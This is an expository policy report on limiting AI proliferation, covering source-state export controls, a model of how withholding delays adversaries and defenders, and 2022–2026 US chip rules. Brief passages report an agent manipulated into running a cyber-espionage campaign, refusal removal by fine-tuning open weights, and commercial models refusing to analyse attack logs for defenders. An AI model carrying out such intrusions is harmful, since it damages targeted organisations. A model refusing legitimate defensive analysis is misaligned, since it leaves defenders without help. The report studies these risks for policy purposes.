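# Controlling the spread of AI at its source or dealing with the states that receive it

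## The two approaches and the states they concern

Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Other countries get those models, or the means to run them, by buying chips, renting services, downloading published files or copying what they can observe. A government that fears what other states might do with AI can therefore restrict what leaves the countries that make the technology, or it can deal with the governments that receive it, by treaty, bargain, inspection or threat.

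A *source state* is a state whose companies build the most capable models, which in 2026 means the United States and China. A *recipient state* is any other state that obtains chips, services or models from source states, whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile. A *source control* is a rule or company decision that limits the spread of AI where companies make it, such as an export licence for chips, a limit on who may use a service, or a decision not to publish a model. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction between "producer states" and "dependent states".

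### What spreads

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers called *weights*, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. During *training*, computers pass enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and adjust the weights little by little to improve its predictions. *Inference* is running the finished model on new input. Training one of the best models takes months and a large share of a company's chips. Answering one user's question takes very little computing by comparison, but serving millions of users requires big data centres. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.

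With a *hosted model*, users send requests to the servers of the developer or a cloud company and never hold the weights. The company can refuse a customer, watch for abuse and switch the service off. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the weights, run them and modify them. According to Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the difference is that users can run and adapt an open-weight model locally without continuing to depend on a central provider. Meta pioneered open-weight releases with its Llama models. Chinese companies now lead in this area, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen family. Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model further on a small set of chosen examples to remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests.

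A developer without access to a hosted model's weights can collect the model's answers and train another model on them, a technique called *distillation*. This passes on some of the hosted model's capability even while its weights stay on the server.

### How few places produce it

Woodward and Rogoyski say the United States and China together hold about 90 per cent of the computing power that companies use to train and run frontier models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, gave a matching estimate earlier, when it found that in May 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China held 15 per cent.

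The latest figure is lower, at roughly 82 per cent. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page published estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The fall from 90 per cent is not evidence of dispersal, because the older figure covers large clusters and the newer one counts chips wherever they end up. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, gives the American share of newly acquired computing power as 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, above its average since 2022. China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but it depends on weaker ones.

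Chinese estimates use a different measure. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put the United States' share of global computing capacity at 46 per cent and China's at 21 per cent (Li, 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). His figures are for computing capacity in general, so they probably include much besides AI chips, and they are a weaker guide to who can build a frontier model.

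Ownership matters as well as location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, and some of that hardware is in recipient states. For 47 countries and territories, *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates the activities of companies headquartered there from operations on their soil. Swiss-headquartered companies occupy nine positions in the AI supply chain, while operations in Switzerland account for one. For Vietnam, the figures are one and four. The report stresses that neither connection gives a government control by itself.

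One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Training is even more concentrated than chip ownership. The writer Dror Poleg charted the estimated computing power used to train the models in Epoch AI's database of notable systems, and the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The chart therefore leaves out obscure models.

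### Four kinds of recipient

**Hostile states.** Russia, Iran and North Korea are the usual examples. Most of the literature is written from the side of the United States and its allies, so *hostile* here means hostile to them. None of the three is an enemy of China, the other source state, so American controls restrict only their access to American goods and goods that contain American technology. They are also hard to bring into general agreements. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Russia, Iran and a few others reject multilateral collaboration on governing the technology, while many other members of the United Nations are indifferent.

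**Partners that buy large data centres.** The Gulf states are the main example, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the clearest. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) built a financial model of data-centre investment and found that speed matters more than cheap power or tax breaks. A one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American facility more than $500 million over its life. Projects move fastest in the United States and the UAE, so those two rank highest, and companies have a commercial reason to build in the Gulf whatever security officials think of it. A war that delayed Emirati projects by eighteen months would drop the UAE to fourth. A source state can cut off supply to such a customer, but the customer is also a government with thousands of advanced chips on its territory.

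**States that host or tranship chips.** Chips sold legally to one country can be sent on to another, or stay where they are and be rented to a foreign customer. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, which Epoch AI considers consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. A recent American rule requires licences for chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says Southeast Asia is on the list because it has become a smuggling hub. He presumes Brazil is there because it is setting up large data centres for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and others. Renting may matter about as much as smuggling. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria estimates that Chinese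 companies have access to nearly a million H100-equivalents in Southeast Asian data centres (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the common unit), on top of roughly a million Chinese-designed chips at home.

Most countries are **ordinary adopters**. They have no frontier developer and few chips, and they use AI as they use other foreign software. Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, and 30 of those offered the processors that AI needs. Some adopters are rich and have regulators with reach beyond their borders. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls them AI middle powers, which cannot regulate a model at its creation but whose markets give them some influence over how companies deploy it and what developers must demonstrate.

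These are roles more than types of country, and one state can fill several. Brazil, for example, is a host in the American licence rule and otherwise an adopter. A source state can ask a transit state for customs enforcement, a data-centre partner for security and a say over tenants, and a hostile state for restraint, which is much the hardest to verify.

### The risks at issue

Cyber operations are the best documented. In September 2025 Anthropic, an American developer, detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had tricked its coding agent into running an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The group came from a source state, but its tools were unsophisticated and largely open-source, and it seems a competent intelligence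 service in a recipient state could repeat almost all of the method.

Help with weapons mainly means help with biological weapons. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) lists help in creating and deploying them, along with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, as the severe harms that justify governing AI. Influence operations use models to write and target covert propaganda, at home or abroad. Military use covers intelligence analysis, planning, targeting and the control of weapons. A state may pursue military use openly and lawfully, unlike the other risks, so anyone asking it to stop cannot appeal to a general prohibition.

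The last risk is shelter. Even if a government never uses a model itself, the model can be dangerous if the police let criminals or terrorists run it from the country's territory. Ransomware gangs had already done great damage before AI could help them, and a campaign in 2022 led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency. The recipient government can arrest such people and seize their machines, which no company or export office abroad can do.

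### The case for control at the source

If a handful of companies make everything that spreads, and two governments have authority over those companies, then a rule that binds the companies reaches every recipient at once. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes the strongest case for this argument. Frontier training depends on huge, visible, expensive infrastructure, so international governance can concentrate on five to ten companies. The supply chain is narrower than the one for nuclear material. Each sensitive item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Rising costs also keep reducing the number of companies that can compete. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and Belfield thought another such jump possible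 by 2030, with a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it withdrew the models everywhere. Woodward and Rogoyski, who regard this US power as a danger to dependent states, conclude that "whoever produces the frontier controls the frontier". The analyst Leicht, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* summarises him, draws the corresponding lesson for middle powers, that their attempts to constrain frontier development through their own laws were always marginal and now do harm.

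Belfield's scheme also gives recipient governments a role, but as applicants for chips that the source states hold. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would inspect national rules, and only states with certified rules could import advanced chips. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme would be "much less motivating" if more computation stopped yielding better models or if algorithms became much more efficient.

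### The case for dealing with recipients

Kembery took up that possibility. He contrasts the world Belfield describes, which he calls "Big Compute", with "Proliferation", in which rules designed for giant data centres fail to stop small, hidden, decentralised and open-weight models from spreading dangerous capabilities. He cites a projection from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training a model to any fixed level of capability will fall about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, matching the best 2024 model in 2029 would cost about as much as a family car.

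With published weights, even that wait lasts only as long as a download. Nobody can withdraw a file from every computer that holds a copy, and by 2025 the repository Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, as Gomes notes. He concludes that the question is no longer whether to permit open-weight models, since they are already partly available and no single jurisdiction can contain them. He argues that restricting them without offering a governed alternative drives users towards smuggled chips, offshore providers and unmonitored machines, where regulators see less. American restraint would not end the supply either. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face and that developers have built more than 200,000 derivatives of Qwen.

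The policy that follows is less obvious. Just Security calls for the United States to publish more and compete. Gomes proposes a multilateral body with a role like the IAEA's, and chips that can prove what they have been running, which would again depend on manufacturers in the source states and their suppliers. Neither proposes negotiating with recipient governments one by one. The argument for doing so is that once a state holds a capable model, what others can still influence is its conduct, the chips and skilled people it can add, and its treatment of people who misuse AI on its soil. Because the state's government has some control over all three, it is worth negotiating with. This argument is strong for military use and for the sheltering of misusers. It is weaker for a private group that hides from its own government, and weakest where the government wants the harm.

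### Two questions

Much of the disagreement between Belfield and Gomes arises because they mostly answer different questions. Belfield asks how far source controls slow the spread of capabilities that only a few companies have, while Gomes asks what anyone can do about capabilities that have already spread. For example, a state may have last year's open-weight model but be unable to obtain this year's best one. A licence office can then help control access to the newer model but not the older one.

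Their evidence is compatible too. The cost of the best model rises while the cost of any fixed level of capability falls, so Belfield can be right about who gets a capability first and Kembery about how soon others follow. They disagree about the length of the interval between the two. Just Security, though sceptical of a strategy built on denial, grants that export controls may buy time. If the interval is several years, defenders can repair software and governments can prepare. If it is a few months, source controls do little more than delay a problem that recipients will have anyway. The length of the interval is a matter of calculation and measurement, and a single developer that publishes an equivalent model ends the delay for everyone able to run it. Only dealings with recipient states could reduce the *residual risk*, meaning the risk from those states that remains after source contros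 have done what they can.

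## Calculating how much a control at the source delays other states

How long a source control delays other states depends on how many other routes they have to the same capability. A state that cannot get a withheld model can distil it, steal it, build its own or wait for another company to publish a similar one. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives each route a yearly rate, calculates the resulting delay and asks who benefits from it. The paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026, revised in October.

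### How the rates combine

Commey starts with a laboratory that already has a model useful to both attackers and defenders. The laboratory can keep control of access, give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with almost no restrictions. Its choice affects three groups: sophisticated adversaries (S), who have the means to pursue a substitute; defenders (D), the many organisations and software maintainers who protect systems; and opportunists (O), who mostly misuse what is easy to get. A hostile intelligence service belongs to S, but a single recipient state may contain all three groups.

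T_i is the time in years until actor i can first use an adequate *substitute*, meaning another model that gives it about the same capability. The acquisition rate λ_i measures how quickly that tends to happen. At a rate of 0.95 a year, an actor that still has no substitute has a slightly under 2 per cent chance of getting one in the next week, however long it has already waited. The chance of having one by time t is 1 − e^(−λ_i t), and the mean wait is 1/λ_i years.

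Each route k has its own rate, λ_ik, and the actor has its substitute as soon as one route succeeds. The actor is still without one at time t only if every route has failed up to then. If the routes are independent, the probability of this is the product of their separate failure probabilities. Those are powers of e, so multiplying them adds their exponents. The actor's overall rate, λ_i, is therefore the sum of the λ_ik, and the mean wait is 1/λ_i. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give mean waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years.

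### Closing one route out of four

Commey gives the 0.95 only as a total, and nobody has measured how much each route contributes to it. Suppose, for illustration, that published weights contribute 0.60, distillation 0.20, theft 0.10 and the state's own development 0.05. If a control closed the published-weights route completely, the remaining rates would sum to 0.35 and the mean wait would rise from 1.05 to 2.86 years.

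| Time since the model was withheld | Chance of a substitute, all routes open | Chance without published weights | Part of the chance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 38% | 16% | 58% |
| 2 years | 85% | 50% | 41% |
| 5 years | 99% | 83% | 17% |

Whether the control "covers most of the risk" therefore depends on the period considered. It does for a government that needs six months to repair its most exposed systems, but for a government worried about the state's capability in five years, it removes about a sixth of the risk. The share removed can never exceed 0.60/0.95, or 63 per cent, and approaches that figure only over very short periods.

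Closing a route adds less delay while another large route stays open. Stopping distillation while published weights remain available lengthens the mean wait by about three months, from 1.05 to 1.33 years. Stopping it after the published-weights route has closed lengthens the mean wait from 2.86 to 6.67 years. Controls that would each add little delay alone can therefore add much more together.

No single government can close the published-weights route, since companies in both source states publish weights. If American developers accounted for 0.10 of the 0.60 and stopped publishing, the mean wait would rise only to 1.18 years. The remaining 0.50 would depend on Beijing. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports a draft that would restrict exports of weights for models above certain performance thresholds. The draft would exempt open-source technology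 already in the public domain and offer automatic licensing for some open-source exports, so the route could stay largely open even if it became law.

### A capability that is already published

Once a company has published an adequate model, the wait on that route is zero, so the shortest wait across all routes is also zero, whatever the rates on the others. The chance of having a substitute is then 100 per cent at every horizon with or without the control, so withholding another model adds no delay for that capability.

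The delay therefore has to be calculated separately for each capability. Commey notes that a model can be an adequate substitute for finding software vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion on its own. A state may already have everything it needs for the first task but have to wait for the second. If developers withheld every new generation of models, the state in the example would keep everything published before, but would trail each new capability by 1.05 years on average, or by 2.86 years without published weights.

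Commey also compares the welfare effects of control and of publication with safeguards when a state already has an adequate substitute, whether it built, stole or downloaded it. Let d be the yearly harm that domestic defenders would prevent if they had the withheld model, m the yearly cost of extra opportunistic misuse, Δb the change in other yearly benefits, and ΔI the extra one-time loss from an irreversible release. The discount rate ρ converts a one-time loss into a yearly one. Publication with safeguards is better than control when Δb + d − m is greater than ρΔI. The state's own capability is the same either way, so it does not appear in the inequality, and control can be the better policy only because it restrains other people.

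The claim that the wait is zero needs two qualifications. First, weights are useless without computers to run them, and Commey counts a route as complete only when its last component arrives, so a chip control can delay use of a file that is already public. Second, holders of a published model can retrain it, so a file that was not an adequate substitute when it appeared may become one later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts the added risk of an open-weight release as minimal if the release only repeats capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere, but warns that a comparison on the day of release does not establish how much harm may follow.

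### When withholding slows defenders more

Commey's baseline gives adversaries the higher rate. This might be realistic, because a state intelligence service can steal a model or buy access through intermediaries, while a hospital or a volunteer software maintainer will generally do neither. Commey adds up the time each group spends with access, discounting later years at rate ρ. The total for group i is λ_i / (ρ(λ_i + ρ)), which is larger for adversaries exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. Commey calls this "access inversion". With a discount rate of 5 per cent, the baseline rates give adversaries about four months more discounted access than defenders.

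By the same reasoning, immediate publication raises group i's expected capability after H years by q_i e^(−λ_i H), where q_i is how useful the model is to that group and e^(−λ_i H) is the chance that the group would otherwise still be waiting for it. After two years, the gain is 0.15 of the model's full usefulness to adversaries and 0.25 of its full usefulness to defenders. Defenders gain more as long as the model is at least 61 per cent as useful to them as to adversaries.

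However, opportunists' acquisition rate without publication is close to zero, so publishing a model gives them nearly all of its usefulness. This limits the argument for publishing, and is a reason to consider a recipient state's own services separately from the criminals on its territory. The services may lose little from a source control that keeps the model from the criminals for years.

Hugging Face's response to a break-in in July 2026 shows how controls can hinder defenders. The company tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events with models offered through commercial services, but the models refused because the material contained real attack commands. Its staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves. Commey cautions that nobody ran a matched comparison and that the incident does not show that publishing more weights would have prevented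 the intrusion.

Access is only part of welfare, so Commey also compares the policies' total welfare. In the simplest version, an adversary with the capability causes α q_S of harm each year, where α is the harm from one unit of adversary capability. By delaying access, control avoids α q_S / (λ_S + ρ) of harm. With ρ at 0.05, that is one year's worth of harm at the baseline adversary rate and two and a half years' worth if the published-weights route is closed. The comparison weighs this avoided harm against the benefits that control forgoes, including protection by defenders who would otherwise have had the model.

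As λ_S rises and everything else stays fixed, the advantage of control over broad release steadily shrinks. There is at most one switching point, above which release is better. Commey writes it as ρθ/(1 − θ), where θ is the net yearly advantage of control against an adversary with no substitute, as a fraction of α q_S. If θ is 1 or more, which can happen when opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are large, control is better at every value of λ_S. If θ is zero or less, release is always at least as good.

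The switching point is very hard to locate in practice because it is sensitive to θ, which no one has estimated for a real model. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, the switching point is a rate of 0.45 a year (a mean wait of 2.2 years) if θ is 0.90, and 2.45 a year (a mean wait of five months) if θ is 0.98. An error of a few per cent in θ could therefore reverse the recommendation for almost any plausible adversary.

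### A head start for defenders

A laboratory can also give selected defenders the model for a limited period before publishing it. Having the model protects no one until the defenders have found the flaws in their systems and installed the repairs. If they finish at rate μ, and the laboratory publishes after a window of τ years, Commey's chance that they finish before both the adversary's substitute and the publication is

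μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

In Commey's unfavourable case the chance is 0.11. A one-year window gives that result if, for example, defenders need two years on average and the adversary needs three months. A longer window would barely help, because the chance cannot exceed μ/(μ + λ_S), which also rounds to 0.11 at those rates. Only faster repairs or a slower adversary can raise that limit.

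Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about such windows in *The Oracle's Gambit*. They model a contest in weekly rounds. The defender must find a flaw, build a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker needs only to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch. When both sides get each new model at once, better models help the defender little, and the calculated attack frequency rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Giving the defender a head start of 24 rounds, or 168 days, brings it back to 0.27.

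That result assumes that the attacker stays one generation behind for the whole window. At Commey's baseline rate, an adversary has a 35 per cent chance of finding a substitute within 168 days. The speed of repair matters more. Landolt and colleagues use an industry average of about 63 days to repair a known flaw. At that speed, Commey's formula gives defenders an 82 per cent chance of finishing in time, but if repairs take a year on average, the chance is 30 per cent. The 63 days exclude the time needed to find the flaw, so 82 per cent is probably too high. The 168 days are also uncertain, because they depend on a cost of delay that the team chose and on success rates estimated by a panel of simulated experts running on GPT-5.1.

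### Which policy comes out best

Commey also ran a fuller calculation in which harm grows more than proportionally with the capability gap between attackers and defenders. At the baseline settings, the defender-first window gives the highest welfare of the four policies. Commey then tested how far this result depends on the settings by varying thirteen inputs within three nested sets of bounds and taking 2,048 combinations from each set. Each policy gives the highest welfare in some combinations, and the share in which it does so depends strongly on the bounds.

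| Input | Narrow bounds | Reference bounds | Wide bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary rate divided by defender rate | 0.60–2.20 | 0.30–3.00 | 0.15–4.00 |
| Yearly harm from opportunistic misuse | 0.25–1.10 | 0.10–1.40 | 0–1.80 |
| One-time loss from publishing with safeguards | 0.25–0.55 | 0.15–0.65 | 0.05–0.90 |
| Scale of the benefits of wider access | 0.60–1.40 | 0.40–1.60 | 0–2.00 |

There are enough combinations that, if they were random draws, the sampling error on any share would be about one percentage point. But the share of combinations a policy wins depends on the bounds Commey chose, so a large share does not mean the policy is probably right. Even the narrow bounds include cases where adversaries find substitutes more slowly than defenders, so access inversion does not hold in every case.

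Changing only the yearly harm from opportunistic misuse can reverse the recommendation. When that harm is 0.20, the best defender-first window is zero for most ratios of adversary to defender rates, which means publishing at once with safeguards. When it is 1.10, the best window is two years, the longest Commey allowed, at every ratio. The bounds scale the benefits of wider access up and down but never change which policy has the greatest benefits. Commey calls this fixed ordering the most consequential structural assumption.

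### How far the assumptions hold

**Independent routes.** The 2.86-year figure assumes that a state does not respond when one route closes. Commey's treatment of effort suggests that it would. An actor chooses how hard to pursue a substitute by weighing the value of access against the effort required, and an actor with a lower starting rate gains more from extra effort. If the state in the example doubled its rates for distillation and theft, the remaining rates would sum to 0.65 and the mean wait would be 1.54 years. Dealings with the recipient government could also matter here, because a bargain could reduce how much it wants the capability, while a source control makes each unit of effort less productive.

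It is hard to tell from past cases how the routes interact. A record of states that downloaded a model does not show how soon they would otherwise have stolen one. Statisticians have the same problem when patients can die of several causes, because the record contains only the cause that came first. *Understanding competing risks* explains that the dependence between the times at which each cause would have led to death generally cannot be identified from such data.

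Commey also assumes that adversaries and defenders get their substitutes independently of each other, but a published model reaches both at once. If published weights account for 60 per cent of each group's rate, the mean waits and the access-inversion result do not change. However, the chance that adversaries have a substitute after one year while defenders do not falls from 30 to 15 per cent. The fuller calculation, in which a wide gap is especially harmful, therefore probably overstates how much control damages defenders.

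Assuming a constant rate may overstate the chance of a substitute in the first months of a control and understate it later. A route with several stages rarely succeeds early. If the 2.86-year mean wait came from two successive stages of equal average length, the chance of a substitute would be 5 per cent instead of 16 at six months, and 41 instead of 50 at two years. Falling costs raise the rate over time. If the remaining rate of 0.35 doubled every year, the chance at two years would be 78 per cent instead of 50.

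**All-or-nothing access.** In Commey's framework, an actor either has an adequate substitute or has none. Developers have begun to release models that fall between the two. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Such a model might be a full substitute in software development but a poor one in cyberattacks, until further training restores the missing ability. Commey acknowledges that partial substitutes would need a framework with more than these two possibilities.

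Commey chose the rates and bounds to illustrate the mechanisms and did not estimate them from data. The paper lists six quantities that remain unmeasured, including the time a sophisticated actor needs to get an adequate substitute by any route, the time defenders need to turn access into working protection, and the number of attackers whom only free public release would enable. The nearest available measurement is the UK AI Security Institute's finding that leading open-weight models trail comparable closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that lag were the mean wait, the rate for published weights alone would be about 1.7 to 3.0 per year, far above the 0.60 in the example, and the mean wait with every route open would be less than half a year. Commey warns against reading the lag that way, because a model's release date is not the date on which a particular state can use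 it.

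## Chip export controls and rented computing power

Training and running a model both take chips, so controlling chips slows several of the routes in Commey's calculation at once, including the publication of weights by Chinese companies. The United States has had such controls since 2022, long enough for some of their effects and much of the evasion to become visible.

### How a chip control reaches a recipient state

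The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of sensitive goods, each identified by an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips come under 3A090 and the servers that contain them under 4A090. A seller needs a licence to ship a listed item to certain countries, or to certain customers anywhere. This applies to foreign sellers too, because the "foreign direct product" rule extends US jurisdiction to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. US jurisdiction continues after a chip is sold, so an owner abroad may need a licence to resell it or put it to a different use.

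Refusing a state an export licence limits what it can train, since it has to make do with weaker, smuggled or rented chips. This has little effect on most recipient states, which had no plan to train a frontier model. It affects Russia more, as it would a Gulf state with the money to try.

Refusing a state chips also limits how many analysts or automated agents can work with a downloaded model at the same time. The control affects how much the state uses the model more than whether it uses it at all.

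The remaining effect of chip export controls comes through China, whose developers train many of their open-weight models on American chips. If they get fewer chips, they train smaller models or release them less often, and every state that relies on downloading those models waits longer for better ones. This is the only effect that reaches states that never try to buy American chips, and it applies only to future models.

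### The American rules from 2022 to early 2026

The current controls began with a rule of 7 October 2022. It covered certain advanced computing chips, the computers that contain them, and chip-making and supercomputing uses, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). China was the main target. A further rule in October 2023 required a licence to send advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), that rule did not expressly say whether this included chips on which a Chinese company merely rented time. Chinese companies that could no longer buy the best chips therefore appeared able to rent them. Demand for chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and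 Thailand became regular top-ten importers.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a much wider rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It set a worldwide licence requirement and sorted countries into tiers. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the eighteen countries in the top tier had the easiest access, while others faced limits on how many chips they could receive. The framework therefore treated the build-up of computing power in neutral and friendly states as a concern in itself. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the rule, the consultant Jimmy Goodrich asked whether huge national AI facilities on the plains of Kazakhstan would serve American security.

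The diffusion rule also created ECCN 4E091, the first and only American export code for model weights. It covered only "certain advanced, closed-weight, dual-use AI models", according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). An American company would have needed a licence to copy its closed weights to a data centre in many countries, but anyone in those countries could still have downloaded Llama or Qwen. The rule exempted published weights because a licence has no purpose for a file that anyone can already get.

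The rule never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and American allies. Controls on China and most of the Middle East remained. BIS also warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, risked violating American rules, so a recipient state that turns to China for hardware runs a legal risk as well as a technical one.

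The United States then loosened its limits on chip sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow exports of Nvidia's H200. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that officials would consider applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, subject to security requirements. Over three years the rules tightened, expanded worldwide, narrowed and were partly relaxed, so a recipient state planning a decade ahead has little reason to treat any one version as permanent.

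### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, covers the renting of computing power. It formally repeals the diffusion framework, including the weights code, and replaces it with a narrower set of controls. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", as an executive order requires.

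The central provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the seller knows that the centre gives, or will give, companies headquartered in restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 rates 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. The newer B300 rates about 54,000, so 223 exceed it. National Law Review points out that the diffusion rule had allowed each customer more than twice as much, 26.9 million TPP a year, without a licence, although that limit applied to shipments rather than access.

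The restricted list consists of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists 24 embargoed countries, among them China, Belarus, Cambodia, Iraq and Venezuela. National Law Review counts 22. The rule therefore applies to many recipient states, although BIS wrote it mainly with China in mind.

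| Where the buyer or tenant is based | Buying advanced chips | Renting more than 12 million TPP abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, Iran, North Korea and other embargoed states except China | Licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse | Licence, case by case |
| China and Macau | The same, but case by case for some weaker chips such as the H200 | Licence, case by case |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | Licence, case by case; none for American-owned recipients, whose suppliers report monthly | No licence for local tenants |
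| United Arab Emirates | Licence, except in deals among pre-approved companies | No licence for local tenants |
| Most of Europe | No licence for ordinary customers | No licence for local tenants |

Under the written rules, a Russian company faces a less strict test when it rents computing power than when it buys chips. But BIS could refuse every rental application, and separate American sanctions may forbid the deal anyway.

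The table also shows how little the rule deals with recipients that have no link to an embargoed country. A European government can buy as many chips as it can pay for. For Malaysia or Brazil, the licence is a precaution against the chips being passed on to someone else. BIS justifies the rule by the danger of weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, but it attributes those dangers to the restricted countries. The American chip rules no longer address what a friendly or neutral state might do with its own data centre, which the diffusion rule at least limited by quantity.

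To enforce these controls, BIS requires chip suppliers to obtain a data centre's own checks on its tenants, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre does not provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a tenant from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid the controls just by renting through a Singaporean intermediary.

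Some operators already serving restricted companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get permission to continue. BIS set this deadline out in guidance of 1 December and said it would consider requests case by case, according to VOA, the American government-funded broadcaster. The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad stresses in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) that operators must hold the licence by then, and that a pending application is not enough.

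### What a restricted company can still rent

The threshold appears high enough for a determined tenant to train a model of roughly the class of DeepSeek's V3 without a licence. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP rating as the H100. A company that rented 757 H800s, just under the threshold, could have matched that run in about five months, assuming the smaller cluster worked as efficiently. This estimate leaves out the experiments before the run. A run ten times larger would take the same cluster more than four years. At the late-November price of $7.19 an hour for a B300, from an index in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), renting 222 of them would cost about $14 million a year, which many recipient governments could afford.

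Running a finished model is harder to restrict in this way than training one. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Chips in a large training run need such links because they have to exchange results constantly, but groups of chips answering users' questions can work alone, each with its own copy of the model. A company could apparently rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected centres and serve users from all of them without exceeding the threshold anywhere.

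AnJie Broad notes that the text also leaves open whether to measure each restricted customer's access separately or all of their access together. Suppose a data centre has ten Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each. Each tenant uses 6.3 million TPP, and together they use 63 million. The centre is well within the threshold if tenants are measured separately, but five times over it if they are measured together. BIS may settle the point after the comment period, which ends in January 2027.

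The rule leaves two larger openings that are deliberate, or at least visible in the text. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips there have not been exported, so a Chinese company could still rent from one under this rule. This has some logic, because American authorities can inspect those machines and order them switched off. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users. Katten advises clients to confirm that the exemption is available at all, because the rule's introduction appears to say that operators serving such systems will need a licence after 90 days. If the exemption holds, someone has to check that the chips do nothing else, because the same hardware can train a language model.

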